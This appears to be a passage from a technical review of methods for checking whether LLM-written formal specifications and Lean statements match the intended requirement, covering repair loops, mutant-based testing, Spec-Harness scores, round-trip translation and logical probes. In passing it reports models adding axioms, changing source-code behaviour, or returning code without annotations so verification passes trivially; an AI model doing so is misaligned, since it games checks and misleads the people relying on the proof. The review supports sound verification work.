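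If the only question is whether the code meets the requirement, asking an LLM directly currently works better than verifying the code against a generated specification. HoarePrompt, a method in which an LLM reasons through the program's states in ordinary language, accepted 88% of correct programs and 6% of faulty ones with GPT-5.5. Formal verification appears worse than guessing in the study's comparison, but only because of a scoring rule that credits the rejection of a faulty program only if the specification was also classed as faithful. On verification results alone, GPT-5.5's specifications accepted 25% of correct programs and 4% of faulty ones, which is better than guessing but still far behind HoarePrompt. However, HoarePrompt doesn't produce a proof or a reusable specification.

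### What ends the repair loop

Wang and colleagues also tried a workflow that doesn't require the specification to pass verification. The LLM first derives the expected preconditions and postconditions from the requirement alone. It then receives the code as well and writes the full specification. Frama-C returns its result or error message, and an LLM judge decides whether to revise again. The judge can stop the loop while verification is still failing if it judges the specification consistent with the requirement.

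Separating the stages made almost no difference by itself. Across the three models, the number of faithful specifications for faulty programs rose from 676 (24.95%) with a single prompt to 680 with separate stages. Adding the refinement loop raised it to 799 (29.49%).

Surprisingly, refinement raised GPT-5.5's number of valid specifications from 727 to 846 without increasing the number of faithful ones. GPT-5.5 produced 235 faithful specifications with the single prompt, 256 with two stages and 251 after refinement. The drop of five in a single run could easily be chance.

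Wang and colleagues suggest that the judge can't detect when a specification has captured the requirement. GPT-5.5's faithful rate peaked after the first round of repair and then fell, and they think later rounds may bring the specification closer to the faulty code. The experiment doesn't isolate this cause, but the other two models' results are consistent with a limited role for refinement. Their totals of faithful specifications rose because many more specifications became valid, while the share of valid specifications classed as faithful fell from 45% to 43% for GPT-5.4-mini and from 43% to 38% for DeepSeek-v4-pro. A parser's error messages help a model produce valid ACSL, but they contain no information about what the contest problem asked for.

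VeriSpecGen, a system described by Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, ends its loop with tests derived from the description. The model that writes the Lean specification sees the description and the signature but no implementation. The process has five steps:

1. An LLM splits the description into small requirements. For "find the most frequent element", these are that the input is not empty, that no other element occurs more often than the result, and a rule for ties.
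2. It writes tests for each requirement: correct pairs of input and output, invalid inputs, and valid inputs with wrong outputs. The system records which requirement each test belongs to.
3. It writes a specification, and Lean tries to prove that the specification gives the right verdict on each test. An LLM judges only the tests that Lean can't decide.
4. If a test fails, the model receives the requirement behind it and repairs that clause. In the example, the first draft accepts 2 as the answer for the list [1,2]. This breaks the rule for ties, so the repair concerns only that rule.
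5. Once every test passes, an LLM writes new tests designed to break the specification. The loop ends when none of them succeeds, or after 25 rounds.

With Claude Opus 4.5, this process scored 86.6% on VERINA, against 59.0% for a single attempt. Ye and colleagues also tested simpler loops with the same limit on rounds. Letting the model judge its own specification gave 72.2%, and using tests without the list of requirements gave 73.8%. With a weaker model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the simpler loops lowered the score from 29.3% to 27.0% and 20.9%, but the full process raised it to 50.3%. A test result alone seems to be poor guidance for a weaker model. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of splitting up the description from that of linking each failure to a requirement, because the simpler test loop lacked both.

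VeriSpecGen still relies on code, because it runs a program to find the correct output for each test. In this experiment, an LLM wrote that program from the same description. The specification can't copy the program's formulas, but if the program handles ties wrongly, for example, the tests will too, and the loop will change a correct specification to match them. The system had no access to VERINA's own tests, so its score already reflects any such errors, but in everyday use there are no hidden tests to reveal them.

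### Why the success rates differ so much

The main studies report best results between 28% and 87%, but they count different things.

| Study | Language | The model sees | A specification succeeds if | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues (VeriSpecGen) | Lean | Clarified description and signature | It matches a reference, by proof or by tests | 86.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, faulty programs | ACSL | Contest problem and faulty code | Verification fails and tests class it as faithful | 32% |
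| Yang and colleagues | Rocq | Description and correct code | An LLM proves that it accepts every correct example, and can't prove that it accepts a wrong one | 28.05% |

Two of these studies tested Claude Opus 4.5, so their results can be compared using the same model. It scored 59.0% on VERINA and 14.63% in Yang and colleagues' study when writing a specification in one attempt. The repair loop therefore accounts for only part of the gap between 28% and 87%.

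Some of the remaining gap comes from the specification language. Only 98 of Claude's 164 Rocq specifications compiled, so 40% of the tasks had failed before anyone checked whether the specifications captured the intended behaviour. Yang and colleagues found that, on these fairly simple tasks, invented syntax and type errors were more common than choosing the wrong behaviour.

Most of the remaining specifications failed at scoring. Each task has an average of about 756 correct examples, and an LLM has to construct a Rocq proof for each one. Claude's specifications passed on the first example in 74 tasks and on all examples in 24. A missing proof counts against the specification, even if the specification is correct and the prover failed to find the proof. VERINA, by contrast, has a median of 5 correct and 12 incorrect tests per task, and relies on them when its prover can't decide.

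Yang and colleagues measured how much the prover affects the scores by scoring their experts' specifications in the same way. Only 30.49% passed the correct examples. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which wrote the best generated specifications and also served as the prover, scored 28.05%. Both scores are close to the limit of what the prover could establish, so they don't show that 72% of Gemini's specifications were wrong, or that it writes specifications nearly as well as the experts. As with Frama-C, a completed proof is reliable evidence for exactly what it proves, but a failed one is ambiguous.

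The tasks also differ. VERINA rewrote short or ambiguous descriptions to spell out the inputs and outputs, and its reference specifications have a median length of four lines. A specification there only has to relate an input to an output, while one in Wang and colleagues' study also has to deal with memory and loops in C, and the prompt contains faulty code that can mislead the model. The 86.6% is good evidence that a test-driven loop helps when the description is clear and the task is small, but none of these studies estimates how often an LLM will capture a vague request about a large codebase.

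### When to show the code

The model should see the code when the code defines the correct behaviour. For example, a team that wants to rewrite an old but trusted program needs a contract for what the program does now, and showing the model only the code gave the highest verification rate. The team should label the contract as a description of existing behaviour, since it can't reveal a fault in the program it came from.

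If the code is what needs checking, it is safer to write the contract (the precondition and postcondition) from the requirement and the signature, and have someone review it, before the model sees the code. The model can then add invariants and other proof annotations, with instructions not to change the contract. None of these studies tested exactly this arrangement. Wang and colleagues' two-stage workflow is the closest, but its second stage could rewrite the contract. Once the contract is fixed, comparing versions reveals any later change, such as the axioms that GPT-5 added in Kim and colleagues' study. The program should be compared too, because in the VeriFast study the models changed the behaviour of the source code in 9% of their outputs, sometimes by adding or deleting an "if" statement.

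A repair loop can feed syntax errors back to the model freely, as long as the model doesn't fix an error by deleting the clause that caused it. When a proof fails, someone should find out whether the cause is a missing annotation, a limit of the prover or a real disagreement between the contract and the code before letting the model revise the contract. Running the contract on a few inputs with known answers often shows whether there is a real disagreement. If there is, the loop should stop until someone has checked the contract and the code against the requirement to see which is wrong.

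Keeping every draft is also worthwhile. GPT-5.5's specifications were best after one round of repair, so a loop that saved only its final version would have discarded the better ones.

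## Testing a specification against examples and altered outputs

Before anyone writes the program, a tester can check a contract using a few inputs whose correct outputs are known. The contract should accept each correct output and reject wrong ones. A quicker check comes first, to find contracts that allow everything or nothing.

### Contracts that allow everything or nothing

A solver can often answer three questions about a contract without knowing what the user asked for:

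- Does any input meet the precondition? If not, every program satisfies the contract.
- Does every input that meets the precondition have an output that meets the postcondition? If not, no program can satisfy the contract.
- Does the postcondition reject any output for such an input? If not, it is vacuous.

These defects are common among contracts that have passed a verifier. *Spec-Harness* (Misu, Lopes and colleagues, 2026) examined 14,936 verified contracts that six LLMs and two older tools had generated for Java methods. Of these, 22.7% had no postcondition. In more than half of those cases, the model had returned the method without any annotations, so the verifier had nothing to prove.

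Houdini, a tool that predates LLMs, had the highest verification rate but produced some of the worst contracts. It starts from a large set of template conditions and deletes those that the verifier disproves. A verifier treats preconditions as assumptions and never disproves them, so Houdini keeps preconditions that contradict each other. In 90.7% of Houdini's verified contracts that had a postcondition, the precondition ruled out every valid test input.

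If the solver can't answer the three questions, testers can use examples to answer them in part. One correct example that meets both the precondition and the postcondition shows that the contract is satisfiable, and one rejected output shows that it isn't vacuous. The precondition still needs a separate check, because a contract whose precondition is never true accepts every example.

### Correct outputs and altered outputs

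Lahiri (2024), in *Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages*, defines soundness and completeness using tests alone. Let T be a set of correct pairs, each an input i with a right output o. Let M be a set of mutants, which pair the same inputs with altered outputs o′. For a specification S:

Soundness = (pairs in T that S accepts) / (pairs in T)

Completeness = (pairs in M that S rejects) / (pairs in M)

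Lahiri treats soundness as pass or fail, so a specification fails if it rejects even one correct input-output pair. He scores completeness as a percentage because some tasks have several right answers.

The contract for finding the common elements of two lists shows how this works. GPT-4 wrote a version with two clauses:

- If x is in the result, then x is in a and in b.
- No value occurs twice in the result.

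A stronger version changes "if" to "if and only if" in the first clause, so that every common element must also appear in the result. For a = [1,2] and b = [2,3], the correct output is [2], which both versions accept. They differ on one of four altered outputs.

| Altered output | One-way version | Two-way version |
|---|---|---|
| [] | Accepts | Rejects, because 2 is missing |
| [1] | Rejects, because 1 is not in b | Rejects |
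| [2,2] | Rejects, because 2 occurs twice | Rejects |
| [2,3] | Rejects, because 3 is not in a | Rejects |
| Completeness | 3/4 = 75% | 4/4 = 100% |

Expert reviewers had labelled this one-way version of the contract "strong". Both clauses are true of the right answer, so a reader who checks them one at a time finds nothing wrong.

The percentage depends heavily on the choice of mutants. Lahiri's test used the lists [3,4,5,6] and [5,7,4,10], whose common elements are 4 and 5. The one-way version accepted the altered outputs [4] and [5] and scored 60%. It would have scored 100% if every mutant had added a wrong number instead of removing a right one. In his data, a score of about 66% separated most of the contracts labelled strong from those labelled weak, so the 75% in the table would have counted as strong. A reviewer therefore learns more from the list of surviving mutants than from the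 score.

Altered outputs also have to be wrong. If the request doesn't specify an order, [5,4] is as good an answer as [4,5]. A contract that requires the order of the first list would wrongly reject [5,4], and a careless scorer would count this as a success. Testers should remove altered outputs that are still correct before counting how many the contract rejects.

### Contracts that cannot be executed

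A Python postcondition is ordinary code, so a tester can run it on each pair. A contract in Dafny may contain a condition on all integers, or variables that exist only for the proof, and no computer can run those directly. Lahiri's solution, which he calls symbolic testing, is to have the verifier evaluate the contract on one concrete pair at a time:

1. Keep the method's signature and contract, and delete its body.
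2. Write a new body that fixes the inputs to those of the test and returns the expected output.
3. Ask Dafny to prove the postcondition. If the proof succeeds, the contract accepts the pair.
4. Replace the output with an altered one and try again. If the proof now fails, count the mutant as rejected.

A failed proof can mean either that the specification rejects the output or that the verifier could not find a proof. Lahiri therefore tests altered outputs only after the correct ones have verified. The two proofs then differ in a single value, and he conjectures that a failure nearly always means a real rejection. Misu, Lahiri and colleagues later replaced this conjecture with a second proof. Their tool tries to prove that the specification accepts an input-output pair, and also tries to prove that it rejects the pair. If neither proof succeeds, the tool leaves the pair out of the score.

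When Lahiri wrote the paper, the method worked on 64 of the 153 contracts in his dataset. Many of the others failed because his script could not parse them, but some were hard for the verifier, Dafny. To confirm that 97 is prime, for example, Dafny has to check every number up to 96, which it does not do without help.

Even so, symbolic testing found errors that the human reviewers had missed. Besides the common-elements contract, two others labelled strong were too weak. One, for the largest difference between any two numbers in a list, required only that no difference exceed the result, so it would accept 1,000 for [1,2,5]. The other, for removing one list's elements from another, allowed the result to omit elements that should have stayed.

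In three more cases, a contract labelled strong failed the soundness check because the test was wrong. Someone had made mistakes copying the tests from Python, and one test gave the cube of 5 as 25. When a contract rejects a supposedly correct example, the tester should recheck the example before repairing the contract.

Dafny also allows a test that needs no mutants. When one method calls another, Dafny checks the call using only the called method's contract, not its body. A test can therefore call the method on [1,2] and [2,3] and assert that the result is [2]. The assertion fails if the contract allows any other output, including outputs nobody thought to try. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* uses such assertions and reports that they effectively reveal incomplete postconditions. The check suits tasks with a single correct output, because it fails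 every contract that rightly allows more than one. Lahiri considered an equivalent check and decided against it, partly for this reason.

### Separate scores for preconditions and postconditions

Preconditions can be wrong too, and the repair may go in the opposite direction. Misu and colleagues give the example of a Java method that swaps the case of a letter and returns any other character unchanged. An LLM wrote a contract with this content:

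- Precondition: the character lies between "A" and "z" in the character table.
- Postcondition: if the character is a lower-case letter, the result is some upper-case letter.

For the input "a", the postcondition accepts "Q" as well as "A". For the input "B", it accepts any output. The precondition excludes "+", although the method handles it correctly. The postcondition needs to be stronger and the precondition weaker, but a single score cannot show both problems. An earlier measure, which counts how often verification fails on altered versions of the program, gave this contract a score of 0.36. Deleting the faulty precondition raised the score only to 0.39.

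Spec-Harness therefore reports four scores, each the share of checks with the right verdict.

| Score | Tested on | A low score means |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition correctness | Valid inputs with correct outputs | The postcondition rejects right answers |
| Postcondition completeness | Valid inputs with altered outputs | The postcondition is too weak |
| Precondition correctness | Valid inputs | The precondition is too strong |
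| Precondition completeness | Invalid inputs | The precondition is too weak |

Of the verified contracts, 65.2% scored at least 0.75 on postcondition correctness, 40.1% did so on completeness, and only 35.6% did so on both. Contracts without a postcondition, and those that came with altered code, counted as zero. Most of the models are no longer current, so these figures are weak evidence about today's best ones, but they show that many contracts can pass verification without correct and complete postconditions.

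Two senior PhD students rated 100 of the contracts without seeing the scores. Their judgement of whether a contract was adequate matched the combined postcondition score in 67 cases. Most of the mismatches came from preconditions that excluded valid inputs. Such preconditions lower postcondition completeness but not postcondition correctness, and a low completeness score doesn't identify the precondition as the cause. A tester should therefore look at all four scores.

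The scores also help as feedback. Misu and colleagues let coding agents run Spec-Harness while they worked, then graded the final contracts on tests the agents had not seen. With OpenAI's Codex, the share of tasks with a verified contract that reached 0.75 on both postcondition scores rose from 60% to 75% on one benchmark and from 25% to 41% on the other. Claude Code improved from 52% to 62% and from 23% to 28%, though the second gain could be due to chance. Stronger postconditions are harder to prove, so Claude Code's verification rate fell, from 68% to 45% on the harder benchmark, and that rate alone would have made the feedback look harmful.

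Spec-Harness gets its expected outputs by running a reference program known to be correct. In this study, the models wrote their contracts from the code, with revealing names removed. The scores therefore measure how well a contract describes correct code. When the code itself needs checking, the expected outputs have to come from elsewhere, such as worked examples in the request or a user who approves proposed tests.

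The choice of invalid inputs raises a similar problem. Spec-Harness counts an input as invalid if the reference program crashes or times out on it. Ye and colleagues describe a VERINA benchmark task whose text states that all the integers in two lists are unique. The generated precondition was just "true", and a test input with repeated integers exposed the error. A search for crashes would miss that input if the program ran normally on lists with repeats.

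### Too few examples

Any finite set of tests leaves cases out, and branch coverage, the usual measure of thoroughness, can be misleading. In *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026) asked 24 LLMs to write Python preconditions and postconditions for 40 tasks, ten times each. The researchers wrote 603 tests for the postconditions by hand. These tests exercised every branch of the reference programs, which many teams would consider thorough.

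The researchers then added 1,662 automatically generated tests. One tool searched for new inputs, and the reference program supplied the correct outputs. A second tool made small changes to the program, and the researchers ran the changed versions to get wrong outputs. They used a reference postcondition to determine which outputs were right.

Claude 3.7 was the best model in the study, but the new tests exposed faults in 32 (9.6%) of its postconditions that the manual tests had accepted. One likely reason the manual tests missed these faults is that branch coverage measures how much of the program the tests exercise, while a postcondition can be wrong about outputs that the correct program never produces.

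Correct examples and altered outputs can each reveal faults that the other misses, as an example from the paper shows. For a program that returns the largest number in a list, one faulty postcondition also requires the result to be at least 0. It wrongly rejects a correct example only when all the numbers are negative, such as [−5,−2,−10] with the answer −2. Another omits the requirement that the result come from the list, so the only wrong outputs it accepts are those that are too large, such as 20 for [5,2,10].

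A few well-chosen examples can still test a specification well. Misu and colleagues chose examples to reach new branches and expose new program faults. On a sample of 360 contracts, using five pairs per task instead of twelve changed the share of contracts reaching a given score by about 2 percentage points on average, and by at most 5.6. The tasks were short benchmark methods, and larger functions would presumably need more pairs.

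*Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (Cunha and Macedo, 2025) shows how a sensible pair of examples can miss a common mistake. The paper uses Alloy, a language for describing a domain through sets and relations. For the requirement "Only students can be enrolled in courses", GPT-5 wrote one example to accept, in which a student is enrolled in a course, and one to reject, in which a professor who is not a student is enrolled in two courses.

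The formula "no professor is enrolled in a course" classifies both examples correctly, but it is wrong because the model allows a person to be both a professor and a student. A third example, in which such a person is enrolled in a course, would reveal the error. This formula was the most common wrong answer among the researchers' own students. Cunha and Macedo found that GPT-5's tests catch many wrong specifications written by people, but they recommend combining these tests with other checks, such as proving simple facts that should follow from the specification.

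### Mutants that nobody would write

Most tools alter outputs mechanically. Lahiri's tool adds or subtracts a random number between 1 and 10, changes a character, or drops or inserts a list element. A contract can reject all of these altered outputs and still accept an error a programmer is likely to make. In his 2026 article, Lahiri says that altered outputs should reflect natural mistakes, including those AI systems make.

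One of Prasetya and colleagues' tasks asks for the string with the longest "stutter", meaning a run of the same letter. None of the 24 models formalized it correctly. The solutions by Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0 passed 93% of the tests and failed the three that checked whether repeated digits count. A random change to the output would not reveal this error unless the input contained a run of digits, so someone has to notice the word "letter" and write a test for it.

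Real bugs are a harder test than random changes. Before Lahiri's 2024 paper, Endres and colleagues tested LLM-written postconditions on Defects4J, a collection of hundreds of real bugs from large Java projects. According to Lahiri, the postconditions caught one bug in eight, including some that the established tool Daikon had missed. The models were of the GPT-4 generation, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The share of bugs caught also measures something different from a mutant score, because a postcondition can describe a method correctly and still be unrelated to the bug.

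Where a record of real mistakes exists, it can replace invented ones. Cunha and Macedo had thousands of student attempts to draw on, which included 161 different wrong formalizations of the enrolment requirement alone. Without such a record, a tester can work out the output under each plausible misreading of the request and use those outputs as mutants. (For an optimisation model, the tester can instead change the input data and see whether the optimum moves in the right direction.)

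### Tests that share the misreading

Suppose a user asks to "remove duplicates", meaning that any repeated number should be removed entirely, but an LLM writes a contract and tests that keep one copy of each number. For [1,2,3,2,4], the expected output in the test is [1,2,3,4]. A mutation tool can drop the 2 from that output and produce [1,3,4], the answer the user wanted. The contract rejects it, which raises the contract's completeness score.

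No published study seems to measure how often a generated specification and generated tests share a misreading in this way. The closest evidence concerns tests and code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) gave five LLMs programming tasks for which the researchers had collected faulty programs. Tests that a model wrote from the task description in a fresh conversation detected 25% of the faults, compared with about 14% when the conversation already contained the faulty program.

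Tests the model wrote from both the description and the code detected only about 2 percentage points more faults than tests it wrote from the code alone, and the difference was not statistically significant. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests didn't close the gap either. A contract in the prompt might mislead a model in the same way as code, but the study didn't test this.

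In *When Verification Is Not Agreement* (Maji, 2026), one LLM turned the numeric entry criteria of clinical trials, such as age limits, into a Dafny condition, and another wrote code to meet it. When both LLMs received the same list of facts extracted from the text, the code verified in 50 of 52 cases and the check caught every mutant. Any mistake in that list would have gone into both the condition and the code, so neither the proof nor the mutants could have revealed it.

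Maji then had each LLM read the original text separately. With GPT-4.1-mini in both roles, the code met the condition for only 59.3% of the documents. In 26.4% the two readings contradicted each other, and in the remaining 14.3% one left out something that the other included. These figures probably overstate how much a model disagrees with itself, because in one role the model was told to read the text literally and in the other to identify the clinical intent, including limits that the text only implies. The study also had no human answers to compare with, so agreement between the readings doesn't establish that they are right.

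Separate readings can't remove errors that models share. Claude 3.7 and Gemini 2.0, which come from different companies, made the same mistake about repeated digits. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) similarly reports that LLM-written test suites target errors typical of LLMs and miss more of the bugs in human-written code.

Generated tests are also often wrong. In *Aligning Requirement for Large Language Model's Code Generation* (2025), an average of 60% to 73% of LLM-written test cases were correct, depending on the model and benchmark. *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026) reports 35% to 51% for a Gemma model on a harder benchmark. Newer models probably write better tests, but a contract that fails a generated test may still be right.

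It is safer to generate the tests from the request alone, in a fresh conversation that doesn't include the contract or the code. If a test and the contract disagree, someone should check the request to see which is wrong, or whether the request allows both readings. Even if they agree, someone should check the expected outputs against a source other than the model, at least for inputs where plausible readings of the request lead to different outputs.

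## Checking formal statements by translating them again and comparing

Lean can certify a proof of a true theorem that differs from the intended one, as with the altered theorem about compact sets. Someone who relies on Lean doesn't have to read the proof, however long, but still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses.

### What a Lean proof leaves open

In August 2026, OpenAI released ten AI-generated results with Lean proofs, including work that resolves two problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. According to *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, a blog post by the company noze, anyone can confirm by machine that the ten main files contain no `sorry`, the keyword that makes Lean accept an unfinished proof, and add no axioms to Lean's three standard ones. But a person has to read each Lean statement to judge whether it is the conjecture named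 in the title. OpenAI states in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that its staff helped formalize the proofs and that it takes responsibility for their correctness.

The October 2026 release was far larger, at 722 manuscripts. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalization, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts for errors in less than a day. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* includes OpenAI's warning that some of the unformalized results could contain issues. MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland is also most worried about the proofs that Lean has not checked. Both concerns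 are about faulty proofs, but a formalized result can still have a correct proof of the wrong statement.

The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean formalization. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code does not correspond to the paper. Hansen thinks the code does contain a solution, and OpenAI thinks its models may have found two different proofs. If Hansen is right, the theorem is proved, but a referee still needs to check the paper's argument because Lean checked a different one.

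ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics in Lean, contains a wrong statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (Feng, Mao and colleagues, 2026) traces the error to a convention in the source, a linear algebra textbook by Axler. Early in the book, Axler lets F stand for either the real or the complex numbers. A later statement about a vector space V doesn't repeat the convention. ProofNet's Lean version of that statement covers only the complex numbers, so an AI that proves it hasn't proved the real case.

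A theorem can be true over the complex numbers but false over the real numbers. For example, every linear operator on a nonzero finite-dimensional complex space has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that the operator only rescales, but a quarter-turn of the real plane has none. Experts had curated ProofNet, but the error remained until a second group of experts re-examined the benchmark and changed the statement to cover both real and complex numbers.

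### The round-trip check

Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, propose a check that needs no reference formalization. They tested it on Texas statutes instead of mathematics. Suppose a traffic rule requires a driver who turns to signal for at least the last 100 feet, unless a police officer is directing traffic. The check has four steps:

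1. An LLM translates the rule into a logical formula.
2. An LLM that sees only the formula describes it in English.
3. An LLM that sees only this description translates it into a second formula.
4. A solver looks for a situation in which one formula is true and the other false. If there is none, the formulas are equivalent and the rule passes.

If step 2 turned "at least 100 feet" into "more than 100 feet", the solver could return the case of a driver who signals for exactly 100 feet, which satisfies the first formula but not the second.

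When the formulas differ, an LLM diagnoses where the meaning changed. It compares the rule with the first formula, then the first formula with the description, then the description with the second formula, and stops at the first mismatch. Its explanation may mention only the two texts on either side of the faulty step. Another LLM call uses the explanation to repair that step's output, and the later steps run again. The loop ends when the formulas agree or after three rounds.

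Amrollahi and colleagues ran this on 150 traffic rules and 77 rules about hunting, fishing and wildlife, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2. They compared the diagnosed repair with two simpler ones: repairing a randomly chosen step and starting again from the original rule. The table gives the share of rules whose two formulas agreed.

| Rules and model | No repair | Random step | Start again | Diagnosed step |
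|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic, Claude | 44.7% | 66.7% | 64.7% | 85.3% |
| Traffic, GPT | 61.3% | 78.7% | 84.7% | 82.7% |
| Wildlife, Claude | 62.3% | 77.9% | 81.8% | 85.7% |
| Wildlife, GPT | 67.1% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 78.9% |

Diagnosis helped Claude most on the traffic rules. The small lead diagnosis had on the wildlife rules disappeared when the researchers repeated the experiment twice. For GPT-5.2, starting again worked better, because GPT-5.2 identified step 1 as the source of the error in 83% of traffic diagnoses and 97% of wildlife ones. Most of this bias came from the instruction to check the steps in order. When a new prompt told GPT-5.2 to consider all three steps together, it identified step 1 in only 9% of the same traffic failures and 16% of the wildlife ones. With Claude as the diagnoser and GPT-5.2 doing everything else, agreement rose to 90.7% on the traffic rules and 94.7%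 on the wildlife rules.

### What agreement cannot reveal

Suppose the first formula omits the exception for police officers. An accurate description of that formula also omits the exception, and an accurate translation of the description gives an equivalent formula, so the rule passes the check. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the check can't detect an omission that both formulas share.

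This limitation extends beyond the example, because the check uses the original rule after step 1 only if the formulas disagree. If steps 2 and 3 were always accurate, every rule would pass, however wrong its translation in step 1 was. The check detects an error in step 1 only if a later step undoes it, for example if the model in step 3 restores an exception to the rule that it learned from traffic law in training. More accurate translation in steps 2 and 3 could therefore make a pass less informative.

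A failure doesn't show that the first formula is wrong either, since the fault may lie in step 2 or 3. One of the researchers, who has training in formal methods, judged 25 of Claude's first formulas without knowing which had passed. Thirteen of the 14 that passed were faithful, as were 8 of the 11 that failed. The other four each had one detail wrong. The formulas that passed were faithful more often, as they should be if the check works, but this result is based on one reader's judgment and a handful of rules.

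A separate language model, much smaller than Claude or GPT-5.2, compared each original rule with the English description from step 2 to judge whether one implied or contradicted the other. After diagnosed repair, it found the two texts unrelated or contradictory for 15% of the rules that passed and 31% of those that failed. These percentages are rough because the model is unreliable on legal text, but rules with unstable translations do seem more likely to be mistranslated.

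In the same data, diagnosed repair raised agreement from 57% to 83% across both sets of rules and both models, but the number of unrelated or contradictory descriptions barely changed, from 86 to 80 out of 453. One reason is that Claude blamed step 3 in more than half of its diagnoses. Repairing step 3 changes the second formula, but someone will use the first. If the diagnosis is right, the first formula was already fine and the repair only corrects the check. A higher agreement rate therefore doesn't measure how much the formalizations improved.

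No repair method worked for 26 of the rules. These included rules with nested conditions, exceptions, or thresholds that depend on another quantity, and some needed a concept missing from the fixed vocabulary. Step 2 tended to restate exceptions as positive rules, and step 3 then formalized the opposite of what the statute says. A reviewer with little time could start with these kinds of clauses.

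The method is harder to apply to mathematics. The solver answered every question about the Texas rules in under a second, but no procedure can decide in general whether two Lean statements are equivalent. Even a proof of equivalence may not show that two statements mean the same thing, as with the two true versions of the theorem about maxima on compact sets. Amrollahi and colleagues don't claim that their results transfer to other kinds of text.

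### Comparing the description with the source

A simple change keeps the original text in the check. An LLM describes the formal version in English, and an LLM compares that description directly with the original text. If the formal version omits something, the original text has a clause with no counterpart in the description.

Liu and colleagues do this for Java assertions. Their judge checks whether each clause of the description appears in the original sentence, and vice versa, then gives a score of up to 1. In their "valid index" example, the candidate that excludes insertion at the end scores 0.525 because the judge detects the words "less than the list size" in its description. The researchers discard candidates that score below 0.6.

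The candidate that fails when the inserted item is null scores a perfect 1. Its description states that the element at the index "equals the inserted element", which is what the original sentence requires. The fault is in how the Java code tests equality, a detail lost in the English description. Randomly generated test inputs exposed the fault. Descriptions of mathematical statements can hide details in the same way. For example, "the difference of m and n" sounds right even if m and n are Lean's natural numbers, whose subtraction stops at 0.

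### Testing what a statement implies

Mohammad and Sheikh test a formal statement without translating it back into English. They check its logical relations to other statements, called probes, which an LLM derives from the informal text. Some probes should follow from the formal statement, and others should be enough to prove it.

If the intended claim is that a whole number n is divisible by 6, then a correct formalization must imply that n is even and must hold whenever n is divisible by 12. The candidate "n is divisible by 3" fails the first test, since 9 is divisible by 3 but not even. The candidate "n is divisible by 24" passes the first test, because every multiple of 24 is even, but fails the second, since 12 is not divisible by 24. The method needs both tests because the first catches candidates that are too weak and the second catches those that are too strong.

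To write useful probes, the system first introduces a deliberate error into the informal statement, for example by removing a hypothesis or swapping two quantifiers. It then asks an LLM for probes that distinguish the original from the altered version. Another model translates the probes into Lean, which has up to 30 seconds to decide each implication.

One of the paper's cases concerns the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. Uniform continuity means, roughly, that one limit on steepness works across the whole interval. The candidate omitted the word "closed". A probe applied the candidate to 1/x on the open interval from 0 to 1, where the function is continuous but becomes arbitrarily steep near 0. The system flagged the candidate because it falsely implies that 1/x is uniformly continuous on that interval.

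### How well the probes work

Mohammad and Sheikh tested the method on DriftBench, a collection they built of about 2,100 pairs, each containing an English statement and a candidate Lean version. They give the total as 2,183, but the entries in their breakdown add up to 2,132. They set each method so that it wrongly flagged about 3% of faithful statements, then counted how many unfaithful ones it caught.

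| Method | Unfaithful statements caught | Cost relative to type-checking |
|---|---|---|
| Description compared with the source | 58.9% | 4 times |
| LLM as judge | 63.3% | 2 times |
| Probes without deliberate damage | 83.2% | 22 times |
| Probes based on deliberate damage | 89.6% | 26 times |

A version that chooses each new probe according to earlier results caught 89.4% at 8 times the cost of type-checking.

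In a separate set of LLM translations, 19.4% were unfaithful, or 194 in every 1,000. If the benchmark rates held there, the judge would miss 71 of those 194 and the probes would miss 20. About 8% of the statements accepted by the judge would then be unfaithful, compared with 2.5% of those accepted by the probes.

However, the benchmark favours the probes, because its errors were made with the same four kinds of mechanical edit that the system uses to write its probes. The set of real LLM translations, 384 pairs labelled by two experts, is a fairer test. On that set, the probe method agreed with the experts at a Cohen's kappa of 0.77, compared with 0.58 for the LLM judge and 0.81 between the two experts. This is encouraging, but it is a single result from a workshop paper by the method's inventors.

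The divisibility example works because the claim is true for some n and false for others, but most statements that people formalize are supposed to be theorems. Any two provable theorems imply each other, so they have the same consequences and the same sufficient conditions, and a perfect prover would find no difference between them.

Lean with a 30-second limit is far from perfect, so it may prove a probe from one theorem in time but not from the other. The method can catch a true but unintended theorem only because of this limit. It is better justified when the candidate is false, as in the 1/x case, or when the statement is an open conjecture.

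### The guarantee

Mohammad and Sheikh also offer a mathematical guarantee. Let α be the chance that a single probe exposes a given kind of error. If the probes are independent, the chance that all k of them miss it is (1 − α)^k, which is at most e^(−αk). To keep that chance below δ, it is enough to use

k ≥ (1/α) ln(1/δ)

probes. The hardest errors are changed types, with an estimated α of 0.31. For δ = 0.01, ln(100) is about 4.6, and dividing by 0.31 gives 14.9, so 15 probes should catch a changed type with 99% probability.

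This calculation assumes that Lean settles every implication. The paper estimates that Lean fails on about 7% of probes that have a proof within its limits, and lowers the guaranteed probability to 1 − δ − kη, where η is the failure rate. With 15 probes, the result is

1 − 0.01 − 15 × 0.07 = −0.06

A guarantee of at least −6% is no guarantee at all, and adding probes makes it worse.

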